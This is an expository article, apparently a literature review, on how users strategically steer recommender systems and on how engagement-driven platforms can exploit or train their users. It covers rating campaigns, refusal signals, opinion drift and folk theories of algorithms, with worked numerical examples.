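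Of the 21 test users who had shelved Allan Stratton's book, the recommender suggested it to about 10% without the campaign and to all or nearly all with it. The other nine authors also gained substantially, though some gained less, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. Only 10 to 26 test users had shelved each author's book, so the individual percentages are rough. The 80% participation rate is a bigger limitation. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but they didn't test any.

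According to the paper, the platform also gains, even though participants may regard the campaign as a protest. A platform that aims for accuracy benefits from serving the niche readers better, and one that aims for engagement benefits from the additional ratings. The engagement gain follows from the definition, because the model measures engagement by adding up ratings. The model also leaves out the time participants lose to books they don't want. The mathematics doesn't require the boosted item to deserve attention, so a network of fake accounts could in principle use the same method.

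### When the platform wants something else

Haupt and colleagues assume that the platform wants what its users want, and they leave conflicts of interest for later research. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies one such conflict, in which the platform wants people to stay as long as possible. Users decide deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse then determines how long they stay, much as in the model of the party guest and the potato chips.

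One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer's songs keep this person listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10. The platform then earns more by recommending the singer, unless the listener refuses the songs more than two-thirds of the time. The listener gives up some immediate enjoyment with each refusal, and the singer's other fans make it harder for the platform to recognise someone who would prefer calm music.

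Refusing a song is worthwhile only if the listener looks far enough ahead. If users look beyond a critical horizon, they can bring the recommendations into line with their own interests. Otherwise they give in, and the platform in effect trains them. The horizon can be long, which places a heavy burden on the user, but a signal that takes a little effort can shorten it considerably. For example, the listener could show that they don't want more songs like this one by pressing a button that brings no immediate benefit, without having to refuse the song.

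The effort of sending a signal is part of what makes it useful, since people who are happy with a recommended singer have no reason to bother. A "Not interested" button that takes an extra tap may therefore give the platform more information than one that people press by accident, but this doesn't justify a button that users can't find.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* finds a sharper conflict. In its model, users click less often when their opinions have moved too far from where they started. For example, suppose a person with no social network starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and keeps clicking on recommendations at 1. If each new opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinion (0.5), the current opinion (0.3) and the recommendation (0.2), the person ends up at about 0.29. If they stop clicking, they drift back to 0.

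In the full model, friends can still pass on the platform's influence, so not clicking only partly protects users. Users who care enough about keeping their opinions are better off with the cautious policy, while the platform, which earns from clicks, prefers people who click regardless. The film service gained from steering because the horror fan ended up clicking more, whereas in this model the user benefits by clicking less and the platform loses.

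### Knowing the rule

Conflicts of interest also weaken the case for a platform that anticipates steering. In the signalling game, such a platform helps users because it uses what it knows about them for their benefit. A company that wanted longer sessions could use the same knowledge and the same mathematics to choose a rule that made steering more effort than it was worth.

The assumption that users know the rule is even less realistic. Haupt and colleagues make it but acknowledge that real users act on folk theories. Cen and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the algorithm. They suggest that imperfect knowledge would only worsen the problems, but leave that case to future work.

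The worked example shows how much a user can lose through a mistaken belief. A minority user who doesn't know that mainstream items count against them will behave honestly and get 2.05, when avoiding those items would have given them 2.10. Now suppose the platform ignores mainstream items and recommends minority content to anyone who hasn't consumed majority items. A user who wrongly believes that mainstream items count will avoid them and get 2.10, when honesty would have given them 2.40. This user loses 0.30 by steering, about six times the 0.05 that the first user loses by not steering.

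Folk theories also make it harder for a platform to correct for steering. To work out what a skip means, the platform has to know what the user thinks a skip does. Explaining clearly what a skip does would help, but it would also show people who aren't yet steering how to do it.

Other simplifications affect how much users lose by steering. Users in the signalling game don't remember what they have already consumed. Under the rule in the example, someone who did remember could stop avoiding mainstream items after watching one minority item, so they would lose less than the table shows. Real platforms also keep learning after the first phase, as Haupt and colleagues point out. This gives a misclassified user more chances to correct the platform's mistake, but it also means that someone who has been avoiding mainstream videos may never feel safe watching one.
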